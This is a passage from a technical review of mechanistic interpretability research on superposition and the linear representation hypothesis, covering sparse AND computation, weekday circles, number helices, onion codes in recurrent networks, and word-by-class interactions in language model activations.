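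Suppose there are 20,000 neurons, and each one connects to each feature with probability 1/20. About 50 neurons then connect to both features in any given pair, A and B. If A and B are the only active features, each of these neurons outputs 2 − 1 = 1, so their average is 1. If only A is active, each outputs 1 − 1 = 0.

Other active features cause errors, because they sometimes belong to the same subsets. If A is active with three features other than B, each of the three adds 1 to about a twentieth of the 50 neurons, so the reading is about 0.15 instead of 0. If A and B are both active with two others, the reading is about 1.1 instead of 1. These are averages over the random wiring, and some pairs will share more neurons than average with a third feature, so the layer in the proof is made wide enough to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ for every pair and every allowed set of active features.

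For a fixed number of active features, a width of order $(\log d)^8/\varepsilon^2$ is enough. This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but it is a poor guide to the width needed in practice. Shi and colleagues calculate that $(\log_2 d)^8$ is about 25 billion for a million features. At an error of 0.1, the formula then gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as one neuron per pair. Fewer neurons would probably be enough, but the proof doesn't establish a saving at that scale.

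That version also gives each feature its own input coordinate, whereas the inputs to a layer in a language model are presumably already in superposition. Hänni and colleagues handle this case by building a linear readout into the neurons' input weights, so that each neuron estimates the features in its subset and then counts them. The estimates contain interference, which each neuron adds up across its whole subset. The sufficient width rises to about $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms, which is still much smaller than $d$ for large $d$.

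### Errors that build up over layers

If the next layer takes these approximate ANDs as inputs, the errors can grow with every step. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with a correction layer that moves values near 0 or 1 closer to 0 or 1. A deep network built this way can imitate a circuit of AND, OR and similar gates that is $n$ gates wide. If at most $k$ gates are active at each step, the network needs a width of about $k^2 n^{2/3}$, again ignoring logarithms. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that meet this condition.

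If language models compute in this way, small disturbances to their activations should mostly die out, but those along real feature directions should survive better. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this on six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an early activation vector towards a chosen direction and measured how far they could rotate it before an activation near the end of the model changed by a set amount. They took their candidate feature directions from pairs of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

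The models tolerated small rotations in any direction, but they tolerated larger ones towards a mixture of two candidate directions than towards either one alone. The researchers measure this with an exponent, which is 2 if the model treats the mixture like any other direction. It was about 2.3 for the candidate directions and about 2 for random directions and principal components. For two equally sensitive directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that the model tolerates a rotation only about 5% larger towards an even mixture than towards either direction alone. The controls make the effect hard to dismiss, but it is small, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't confirm feature-specific correction without knowing the models' true features.

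### Storing is cheaper than computing

A layer can store $d'$ features in as few as about $\log d'$ dimensions when the number active at once is fixed, according to the earlier bounds for linear readouts. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that computing $d'$ features can require a far wider layer. Their result applies to a single architecture that must be able to perform any task in a large family, given suitable parameters. In the main family, each task is an ordered list of $d'$ pairs of input features, and the network must output the AND of each pair in that order.

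The lower bound comes from counting. Two different tasks need different parameters, and even a single set of $d'$ pairs can be listed in $d'!$ orders. The parameters must therefore hold at least $\log_2(d'!)$ bits, which is of order $d' \log d'$. A network with a fixed number of $m \times m$ weight matrices, and a fixed number of bits per weight, holds on the order of $m^2$ bits. The width must then be at least of order

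$$m \sim \sqrt{d' \log d'}.$$

For a million outputs, $\log_2(d'!)$ is about 18.5 million bits. One matrix with 8 bits per weight needs a width of about 1,500 to hold that many. The storage formula, $\log_2 d'$, gives a width of only 20 before constant factors.

The bound holds even for inputs with two active features. It also holds if the network makes some mistakes, as long as it is right on more than half of the inputs that activate a listed pair. But it assumes that depth and precision are fixed and that the outputs come in a set order. If any order is acceptable, Adler and Shavit prove only a weaker bound.

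A network built for one particular task may be much narrower. The construction of Hänni and colleagues computes about $d^2/2$ ANDs with roughly $\sqrt{d}$ neurons, so its width grows like the fourth root of the number of outputs, compared with the square root in the lower bound. The two results are compatible because there is only one all-pairs task, so the network's parameters do not have to specify which pairs to compute. The width also does not count the readout vectors, one for each pair.

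Adler and Shavit nearly match their own bound with a network about $\sqrt{d'} \log d'$ wide. It has a fixed number of layers, keeps its inputs and outputs in superposition, and computes every AND exactly when at most two inputs are active. For most pairs, it connects both inputs to the same random set of neurons, so that only the two together exceed the neurons' threshold. In the other construction, each feature has its own random set, and pairs are computed where those sets happen to overlap. Inputs that belong to many pairs need a different arrangement. Allowing $k$ active inputs multiplies the width by about $k\,2^k \log d$. For ten active inputs, $k\,2^k$ alone is over 10,000.

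These results suggest that the number of parameters is a better guide than the width to how many features a layer can compute.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Three papers co-authored by Stefan Heimersheim have given changing answers about whether it does.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to test a method of splitting weights into components. The network received 100 sparse features between −1 and 1, and had to output $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ for each feature value $x$. Its residual stream had 1,000 dimensions and carried the features along fixed random directions, and its single MLP layer had 50 neurons. One neuron can compute the ReLU of one feature, so the obvious solution is to handle 50 features perfectly and ignore the other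 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution would give.

Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation". They avoided the term "computation in superposition" because they suspected the solution depended less on sparsity than that term implies, and their experiments could not determine whether it did.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly perpendicular, which causes some interference. To correct for this, the MLP layer had to produce

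$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where $x$ is now the whole list of inputs and $M$ is a matrix that depends on the overlaps between the directions. The target therefore contained a linear mixture of the features that nobody had intended.

The researchers trained the layer directly on this target and varied $M$. Their baseline was the loss from ignoring half the features when $M = 0$. An ignored feature causes no error when its value is negative and an average squared error of 1/3 when it is positive, so the average loss is 1/6 per ignored feature and 1/12, or 0.083, over all 100 features. Networks trained on sparse inputs beat this baseline only when the mixing term was included, and their advantage grew with the size of $M$ up to a point. When the researchers removed the mixing term from a trained network and continued training, the loss immediately returned to the baseline.

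This is good evidence that the original advantage did not come from computing 100 ReLUs. How the mixing term helps is only partly understood. Weights that Bhagat and colleagues derived from $M$ alone also beat the baseline, but by less than the trained network did.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing term. With the usual squared error, the network again learned half the features and ignored the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well. Other exponents above 2 gave the same kind of solution.

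A larger exponent on the error favours many moderate errors over a few large ones. Suppose a network can have errors of 0.8 and 0 on two features, or 0.6 on both. The squares add up to 0.64 in the first case and 0.72 in the second, so squared error favours ignoring one feature. The fourth powers add up to 0.41 and 0.26, so the fourth power favours splitting the error between both. In the storage model of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, squared error was enough to produce superposition.

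The network trained on fourth powers uses a shared binary code, in which each feature strongly activates five to seven of the 50 neurons and each neuron responds strongly to 10 to 12 features. To test whether the choice of neurons identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tried, the second feature then had the largest output. They also replaced the trained weights with a simplified version built from only the code and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a feature's code, one for the rest, and a scale for the output. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for a network that ignores half the features.

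So training can produce a layer that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, at least on this task and with this loss. The code resembles the random subsets in the construction of Hänni and colleagues, but the network computes the ReLU of single features rather than the AND of pairs. Its outputs are also systematically too small, which limits the interference on inactive features. Language models train on a different loss, over predicted tokens, so the experiment doesn't show which solution they would learn.

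Some researchers would also use a different name for the result. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies dense circuits for the all-pairs AND task, uses "computation in superposition" only for networks whose input features are already in superposition. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's main experiment, each input had its own coordinate, though they report that the network learned the same solution when they embedded the inputs along random directions.

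The loss also affects how well a linear rule can separate the features after training. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) trained small networks of this type with twice as many features as neurons, and calculated how many features could be active at once before a linear rule failed, in the worst case, to detect at least one feature. With the fourth-power loss, the limit was four active features for 50 neurons and ten for 400. With squared error, some feature always failed once two were active. But untrained random weights reached three and eight. Training on fourth powers improved the underlying measure by 42% over random weights at 50 neurons, and by only 18% at 400.

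### Readable without being used

A layer with random weights can compute new features as well as preserve the ones it receives. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough MLP layer with random, untrained weights and no biases makes the AND of every pair of its inputs linearly readable, if the inputs are sparse.

"A and B" can be read out by taking the average output of the neurons whose weights on A and B have the same sign, and subtracting the average output of those whose weights have opposite signs. Suppose the weights come from a standard normal distribution and no other features are active. If only A is active, the sign of B's weight makes no difference, so both groups average 0.40 and the difference is about 0. If both are active, the weights reinforce each other in the same-sign group, which averages 0.80, and partly cancel in the opposite-sign group, which averages 0.33. The difference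 is then 0.47. Dividing by 0.47 gives a readout that is close to 1 when both features are active and close to 0 otherwise.

This works because ReLU is not additive, and averaging over many neurons isolates the interaction. The random error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$ for a layer of $m$ neurons. Each pair has a different readout vector, but a probe trained on labelled examples could find it.

XOR, the feature "exactly one of A and B", then becomes readable too, because it equals A + B − 2(A and B). This may explain why linear probes on language models could read the XOR of seemingly arbitrary features, including combinations that would be of little use to a model, a puzzle Marks (2024) raised in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. The number of possible XORs grows exponentially with the number of features, so a model could hardly set aside separate capacity for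 each one. One explanation Marks considered is that XORs are readable "by accident", as a by-product of some other computation.

A successful probe for "French and mentions cats" therefore doesn't show that a model has learned this combination or that any later layer uses it. Hänni and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a large learned set of directions, may also find features that play no part in the model's computation. A model may still use a combination that a probe can read, because a neuron in the next layer could learn the readout vector as its input weights. Testing whether it does requires intervening on the activation and measuring what changes downstream.

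## Which features are not single directions?

Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, numbers on a helix, and the number of characters in a line of text on a winding curve. None of these shapes fits along one direction, but in all three cases the activation vector can still be a sum if a feature may contribute several numbers instead of one. Researchers often cite these shapes as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. A code found in small recurrent networks departs further from the hypothesis, because a vector's length in that code indicates something other than a feature's strength.

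### What would refute the hypothesis?

Lee and colleagues credit Lewis Smith with separating a strong and a weak reading of the hypothesis in 2024. On the strong reading, every feature a network uses has its own direction, so one clear exception would refute it. On the weak reading, only some features do, and no experiment can really refute this because a defender can always reply that the exception was not one of those features. Lee and colleagues question whether the weak reading deserves to be called a hypothesis, although most of the literature relies on it.

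An exception to the strong version can violate either of two conditions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, distinguish the claim that each feature lies along a line from the claim that an activation is a sum of a few features. They dispute only the first. In their version,

$$h(x) = \sum_i V_i\, f_i(x),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is a short list of numbers and the matrix $V_i$ has one column, and so one direction, for each number in the list. If every list has length 1, this is the original formula.

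Chris Olah replied in 2024 that addition is the more important part of the hypothesis, as Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) recount in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. Olah's two conditions are that features combine by addition and that scaling represents intensity, so a feature can have any number of dimensions. A two-dimensional feature meets both conditions if its vector adds to the vectors of other features and gets longer as the feature gets stronger. Engels and colleagues accept this, and call their features "linear" in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

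In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) also distinguish linearity from one-dimensionality. An invertible linear change of coordinates turns lines into lines and planes into planes, but it can turn a circle into an ellipse. The claim that the days of the week lie in a plane therefore needs fewer assumptions than the claim that they form a circle.

Anyone could relabel two ordinary features as one two-dimensional feature. To exclude such cases, Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude might count as independent, which would make a map two features. A circle is harder to split, because a point's horizontal coordinate limits its vertical coordinate to two possible values.

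### Days on a circle

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In both models they found groups in which the days and the months each lay on a circle in calendar order. The circles for days, months and years in GPT-2 all ranked among the top 28 of 1,000 groups by their two measures of irreducibility.

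On an ideal circle, day number $\alpha$ has the coordinates $\cos(2\pi\alpha/7)$ and $\sin(2\pi\alpha/7)$. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, and projecting onto other directions in the plane either gives some days the same value or puts the days out of order.

Engels and colleagues ran a causal test with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They trained a probe to find the circle in the activation at the word "Monday". They then moved the activation to the ideal point on the circle for another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside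 the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

That is good evidence that the rest of the model uses the circle to determine which day the question mentions. A circle can also exist without helping much with the task. GPT-2 has both circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing a day or month at random.

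### Seven points or a continuous ring?

Engels and colleagues had some evidence that the positions between the seven days on the circle are also meaningful, which the circle alone does not show. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moved the activation for "Monday" slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the angle measured time continuously.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week, moved an activation along it in equal steps at layer 2, and measured the effect at layer 28. The layer 28 activation hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

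They reproduced the shifts for early and late times, but these were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. So the model does represent the time of day, but outside this plane.

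Even when the prompt left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", most activations stayed near one of the two days' spokes, and they moved inwards as the odds became more even. This looks like intensity as scaling, with a shorter vector for a less certain day. But an equal mixture of the Monday and Tuesday vectors would lie between the spokes, where the activations did not gather.

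The most direct evidence about addition comes from ordinary web text. Activations for the same day varied widely in the plane, with a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven resulting activations. The scatter fell to 0.23. The preceding text had mostly moved all seven days by the same vector, as it should if the model adds a vector for the context to a vector for the day. (It also stretched or shrank the arrangement somewhat.)

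If only seven positions on the circle are meaningful, "Monday", "Tuesday" and the others could each be an ordinary feature with its own direction. The circle would then describe how seven overlapping directions are arranged, and it would be a weak counterexample even to the strong hypothesis. The evidence for seven separate states is incomplete, because part of the sensitivity pattern comes from the output scores for the names of the days, and it is not yet clear how reliably low sensitivity marks the activations that a model normally produces. Weekdays are also discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour could behave differently.

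*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along such curves closely match distances between the resulting outputs. Gupta and colleagues found that, for weekdays, the smooth response appeared only when they moved the activation in a late layer. When they made the same movement at layer 2, the later layers turned it into steps.

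### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They approximated the activation at the token for the number $a$ by

$$h(a) = C\,B(a), \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right],$$

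with one cosine and one sine for each period $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each column of $C$ is a fixed direction. The circle with period 10 records the last digit, so 7, 17 and 27 share a point on it, and the straight component $a$ separates them. A circle combined with a straight line gives a helix. Here four circles share one line.

To test the fit in GPT-J, the researchers ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one. This raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activation for the right number. The first nine principal components of the real activation raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial in $a$ raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the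 result.

The helix describes numbers in general less completely. On three of five other tasks, it did worse than the principal components. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix scored 5.16 and the principal components scored 6.65, so the model must use some information there that lies outside the fitted helix.

The representation is still additive, because $C\,B(a)$ is a weighted sum of nine fixed directions, with the values in $B(a)$ as the weights. The number $a$ needs several dimensions if it is treated as one feature, but each of the nine values, such as $a$ itself or the cosine of $a$ with period 10, has a single direction if it is treated as its own feature. The scaling condition then applies to each of those values, and doubling $a$ does not double the whole vector.

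Adding two numbers, however, takes more than adding their vectors. On a circle, the answer's cosine is

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b,$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers. For 6 + 8 with period 10, the angles are 216 and 288 degrees. They total 504 degrees, or 144 after a full turn, which is the position of the digit 4. The formula contains products of the two numbers' coordinates, and a product is an interaction. With period 2 it reduces to the XOR of the previous section, since a sum is odd when exactly one of the two numbers is odd.

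Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by rotating one number's position by the other's angle, like the hand of a clock. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly move the two numbers' helices to the last token, and MLP layers 14 to 18 build the answer's helix. The model therefore stores numbers as sums of vectors but uses nonlinear layers for the part of the arithmetic that vector addition cannot do.

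### Calendar questions without turning the circle

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The clock idea suggests that a model would instead turn August halfway round the circle of months.

Feucht and colleagues trained a search procedure to find small subspaces that carry the month, the number of months to add and the answer. At the last token of the question, the model combined the month and the number at layer 18, but the answer months did not reliably form a circle there until layers 22 to 25. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Swaps like this never produced a month, and they gave the predicted sum more than 60% of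 the time if answers that were 100 too high, such as 114, are counted.

Many of the model's wrong answers on the original task came from questions that run past the end of the year. For month questions that it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", swapping the subspace into an addition problem still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

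The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in layer 18, took part in adding months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They wrote to circles with periods suited to decimal arithmetic, such as 2, 5 and 10, instead of 7 or 12. The researchers could also change the answers to calendar questions with probes trained only on ordinary addition, but only at ten times the natural strength, so the later layers may also rely on something other than these circles.

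These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the word for the day or month. The model can use that word's position on the circle to identify which month the question is about, even if it never finds the answer by turning the circle.

### Counting characters on a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a quantity with many more values, the number of characters in the current line of text. When text has a fixed maximum line width, a language model has to predict where each line breaks, although it receives only tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, tracks this character count.

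Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each value of this count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a winding curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still recovered the count after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, because one weighted sum of the activations rises almost steadily along the curve. This high $R^2$ doesn't prove that the count has a single direction, since the curve also bends in directions that the probe doesn't measure and the model can still use.

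The bends help attention heads compare a count with a line width. An attention head compares two vectors by their dot product, and on a suitable curve the dot product can be largest when the two numbers match. If counts and line widths all lay along one straight line from the origin, it would be largest whenever both numbers were large. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that effectively rotate one curve against the other, so that the dot product peaks when the current count is a certain number of characters short of the line width. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain.

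Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would also keep them apart, but it would take 150 dimensions. The six-dimensional curve uses far fewer, though it blurs neighbouring values. Probes trained to identify the exact count were typically off by about five characters.

Causal tests support the claim that the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's leading dimensions from an early layer greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In one prompt, the researchers replaced the average vector for the true count, 42, with the average for other counts. Making this replacement within only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

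Again, only the claim that each feature is one-dimensional fails. The curve can also be described using ordinary feature directions. Gurnee and colleagues found ten learned features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, with two or three active at a time. Adding their directions in varying proportions reproduced the curve closely, apart from mild kinks. The activation is a sum whether the count is described as one curved feature or as ten overlapping features.

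### Storing position as magnitude

Csordás and colleagues found a code that violates more of the hypothesis. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. A GRU reads a sequence one token at a time and stores all the information it retains in a single vector, called the state.

The smallest networks used roughly the same direction for a token wherever it appeared, and encoded its position in the vector's length. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network decodes it layer by layer. Similarly, the number 5.37 is the sum 5 + 0.3 + 0.07, where each digit's place determines its size. No linear function can give the middle digit of every such number. To find it, you first have to recognise the 5 and subtract it. The GRU does the same when it outputs the first token, takes that token as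 its next input, and removes it from the state, leaving the second token as the largest.

The researchers compared three ways of editing the state to make the network repeat a different token. The first replaced a linear subspace assigned to one position, and the second replaced a linear subspace assigned to a pair of neighbouring positions. The third, the onion edit, added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled for the position. The table gives the percentage of edits that worked and the percentage of sequences that the unedited network repeated perfectly.

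| Size of state | Unedited network | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

In the networks with 64 dimensions, probes that removed one token at a time could decode the sequence, but linear probes and an MLP probe designed to read all the positions at once could not. Csordás and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis.

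The state is still approximately a sum of vectors, one per position, if each feature is a statement such as "token c is in position 2". The vector for that feature is the vector for c, scaled to the size used for position 2. The onion edit works by adding vectors, so its success supports this description. Features therefore still compose by addition, but scaling a vector does not change a feature's intensity, because a shorter copy stands for a later position. Linear readout also fails, because the vectors for the same token in different positions are nearly parallel. This makes the state an unusually demanding case of non-linear superposition.

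It's less clear how much this matters for language models. The larger GRUs gave each position a separate subspace, and the onion edit worked on them as well, so a successful edit does not prove that a network uses the onion code. The code also suits only tasks that recall items in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar because they have to fit many features into the residual stream, but the researchers did not test any transformers.

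### Values and presences

Some apparent shapes come from plotting several one-dimensional features together. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, such as "this token is the word cat", from value-coding features, which are quantities such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. A linear classifier recovers a presence-coding feature, and a weighted sum recovers a value-coding one. If a network stores a city's east–west and north–south coordinates, plotting cities by those values produces a map, even though each coordinate has a single direction.

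Prieto and colleagues tested this with a small network that received pairs of cities from the 1,000 largest in the US and had to output which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. Subtracting one city's coordinates from the other's solves the task. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an average $R^2$ of 0.98.

They then tested whether the network used those coordinates. Its normal accuracy was 97.9%. Accuracy fell to 93.2% when they kept only the subspace containing the coordinates and replaced the other dimensions, over 90% of the total, with their averages. It fell to 22.4% when they removed the coordinates and kept everything else. The network therefore relies mostly on the coordinates, but not entirely, since replacing the other dimensions more than tripled the error rate and raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.29.

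A network trained to add whole numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, gave similar results. Its accuracy was 100% normally, 94.0% with only the relevant sines and cosines, and 3.1% without them. Neither dataset had correlations between cities or between numbers that could have produced these circles and maps. The month circle in the bag-of-words models, however, came from how month names occur together in text.

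Prieto and colleagues treat such a circle as a pair of value-coding features, a sine and a cosine, whereas Engels and colleagues would count it as one irreducible feature. Both descriptions fit the same activations, but the difference matters when someone edits them. For example, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), and changing only its second coordinate to 0 gives (0.62, 0), a point inside the circle that doesn't represent any day. Changing just one of a city's coordinates causes much less trouble.

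### The Othello board as a product

In the Othello model from the first section, linear probes read "mine or yours" far better than "black or white". A short calculation shows how one of these can be linear when the other is not. Let $m$ be +1 for a stone that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's stone. Let $t$ be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The stone's colour, with +1 for black, is then

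$$c = m\,t.$$

This product is XOR again, written with +1 and −1. If a model stores $m$ and $t$ along two directions and nothing else about the stone, no weighted sum of the two gives the stone's colour across the whole game. But if a researcher tests only positions where black moves next, $t$ is always +1 and $c$ equals $m$, so the same probe recovers both perfectly. A linear probe may therefore score poorly on "black or white" only because colour is the product of two features that are each linear.

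### Frequent and rare relations

Relations between things, such as the one between a country and its capital, raise a slightly different question. A model that has processed the name "France" may need to get from its activation to one for "Paris". In the simplest case, it could add the same vector for every country. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and others (2025), who allowed a more general linear map,

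$$h_{\text{object}} = W h_{\text{subject}} + b,$$

where $h_{\text{subject}}$ comes from a middle layer and $h_{\text{object}}$ from the last one. The matrix $W$ and vector $b$ are the same for every pair in a relation. If $W$ leaves its input unchanged, this reduces to adding $b$.

In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, such maps tended to work for relations whose subjects and objects often appeared together in the training text, like countries and capitals, and to fail for rarer ones, like companies and their chief executives. Gaps in the models' knowledge do not explain the difference, because earlier work had found that a linear map can fail for a relation the model has learned well. A failure means that getting from the company to the executive takes more than one linear map, but each may still have a direction of its own.

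It is still unknown why frequency would matter. One suggestion is that networks tend to learn efficient ways to retrieve information, which might favour a single map for frequently needed facts, but Lee and colleagues call this largely speculative. The result is a correlation, and the relations also differ in other ways. For example, capitals change less often than chief executives. Training models on the same invented facts at different frequencies would test more directly whether repetition makes a relation linear.

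## How well do sums of feature vectors describe real activations?

Researchers have compared whole activation vectors with sums of feature vectors in two ways. In the first, they start with human-labelled attributes, such as a word and its part of speech, and check whether each attribute adds the same vector regardless of which others are present. In the second, they train an algorithm to find a large set of directions and check how closely a few of them can reconstruct each activation. Sums do well on both tests, but the remaining error is too regular to be noise. Showing that the model uses these particular vectors is much harder.

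### A word, its class and what is left over

The word "walk" can be a noun or a verb. If the activation at a word were a vector for the word plus a vector for its part of speech, going from noun to verb would shift the activation equally for "walk" and for "answer". Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how far language models depart from this. For each word form $i$ and class $c$, they averaged the activation over the sentences in which the word had that class, and split the average into four parts:

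$$M(i,c) = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c).$$

The grand mean $\mu$ is the average over all words and classes. The item effect $\alpha(i)$ is how far the word's own average lies from $\mu$, and the class effect $\beta(c)$ is the same for the class. The interaction $\gamma(i,c)$ is whatever remains. Suppose one entry of the activation vector has these averages:

| | Noun | Verb | Average |
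|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| answer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The grand mean is 5, the item effect of "walk" is 2, and the class effect of verbs is 1. These add up to 8 for "walk" as a verb, but the true value is 9, so the interaction there is 1. In the other three cells it is 1 or −1. Becoming a verb adds 4 to "walk" and nothing to "answer", and no sum of a word value and a class value can reproduce that. Squaring the effects and summing over the four cells to compare their sizes gives 16 for the item effect and 4 each for the class effect and the interaction, or 67%, 17% and 17% of the total.

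An average over fifteen or twenty sentences still contains chance variation, and squaring would count that variation as interaction. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the sentences into two random halves, estimated each effect in both, and took the dot product of the two estimates. The chance variation in one half is unrelated to that in the other, so it cancels on average.

They applied this method to six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three belong to the Pythia family, and the other three were trained on roughly as much text as a child might encounter. For 78 word forms that occur as both nouns and verbs, the interaction at the deepest layer made up 10 to 25% of the item-by-class structure (the three effects together). The word itself accounted for 66 to 85%, and the class for less than 10%. The interaction was smaller, at 5 to 9%, when they compared nouns used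 as subjects with the same nouns used as objects.

These percentages leave out most of what varies between tokens, because averaging over sentences removes the influence of the surrounding text. As a share of all the variation between single tokens, the interaction comes to only 2 to 8% across the two comparisons. Between 56 and 72% of the variation depends on the context. It would be wrong to conclude that everything except the interaction is additive, since the method doesn't test whether context adds a vector of its own or changes how the word and class combine. (The weekday experiment of Gupta and colleagues, in which the preceding text moved all seven days by roughly the same vector, did test this for one small set of words.)

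The interaction was close to zero in the embeddings, which depend only on the token, and grew through the layers. It was about as large in the logits as in the final activations, so projecting onto the output directions does not remove it.

The interaction also contains information about whether a word is used as a noun or a verb. Houghton and colleagues removed each word's average and the direction that separates nouns from verbs across all words, then trained a separate linear probe for each word. In the larger Pythia model, these probes still distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 94% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The model therefore represents a word's use as a verb partly along a shared direction and partly along directions specific to that word.

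Nouns and verbs also appear in different contexts, which could produce the same pattern. To check this, the researchers predicted the activation at each word from the activation at the previous position, using a linear map fitted on other words. The predicted activations accounted for only 8 to 21% of the interaction at the deepest layer. This control is useful but incomplete, because attention heads at the word can bring in information missing from the previous position's vector.

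An interaction between a word and its class is evidence against the claim that activations are a sum of those two attributes, but not against the linear representation hypothesis. For example, "train" means quite different things as a noun and as a verb. If a model represented each meaning by its own direction, the word and its class would interact strongly even if every activation were a perfect sum of meanings.

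Houghton and colleagues also asked whether an interaction can arise when nothing in the language calls for one. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on artificial languages of 60 words and four classes, and controlled how much the word, the class and the combination affected the next token. In languages where the combination had no effect of its own, networks with a ReLU still developed a measurable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% that false alarms would produce. Purely linear networks cannot do this. But the interaction was tiny, with a median of 0.6% of the item-by-class structure in the widest networks. A nonlinearity can therefore create some interaction by itself, though probably not all of the 10 to 25% found in language models. (A transformer does have many more nonlinear steps in which one could build up.)

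### Predicting combinations left out of the fit

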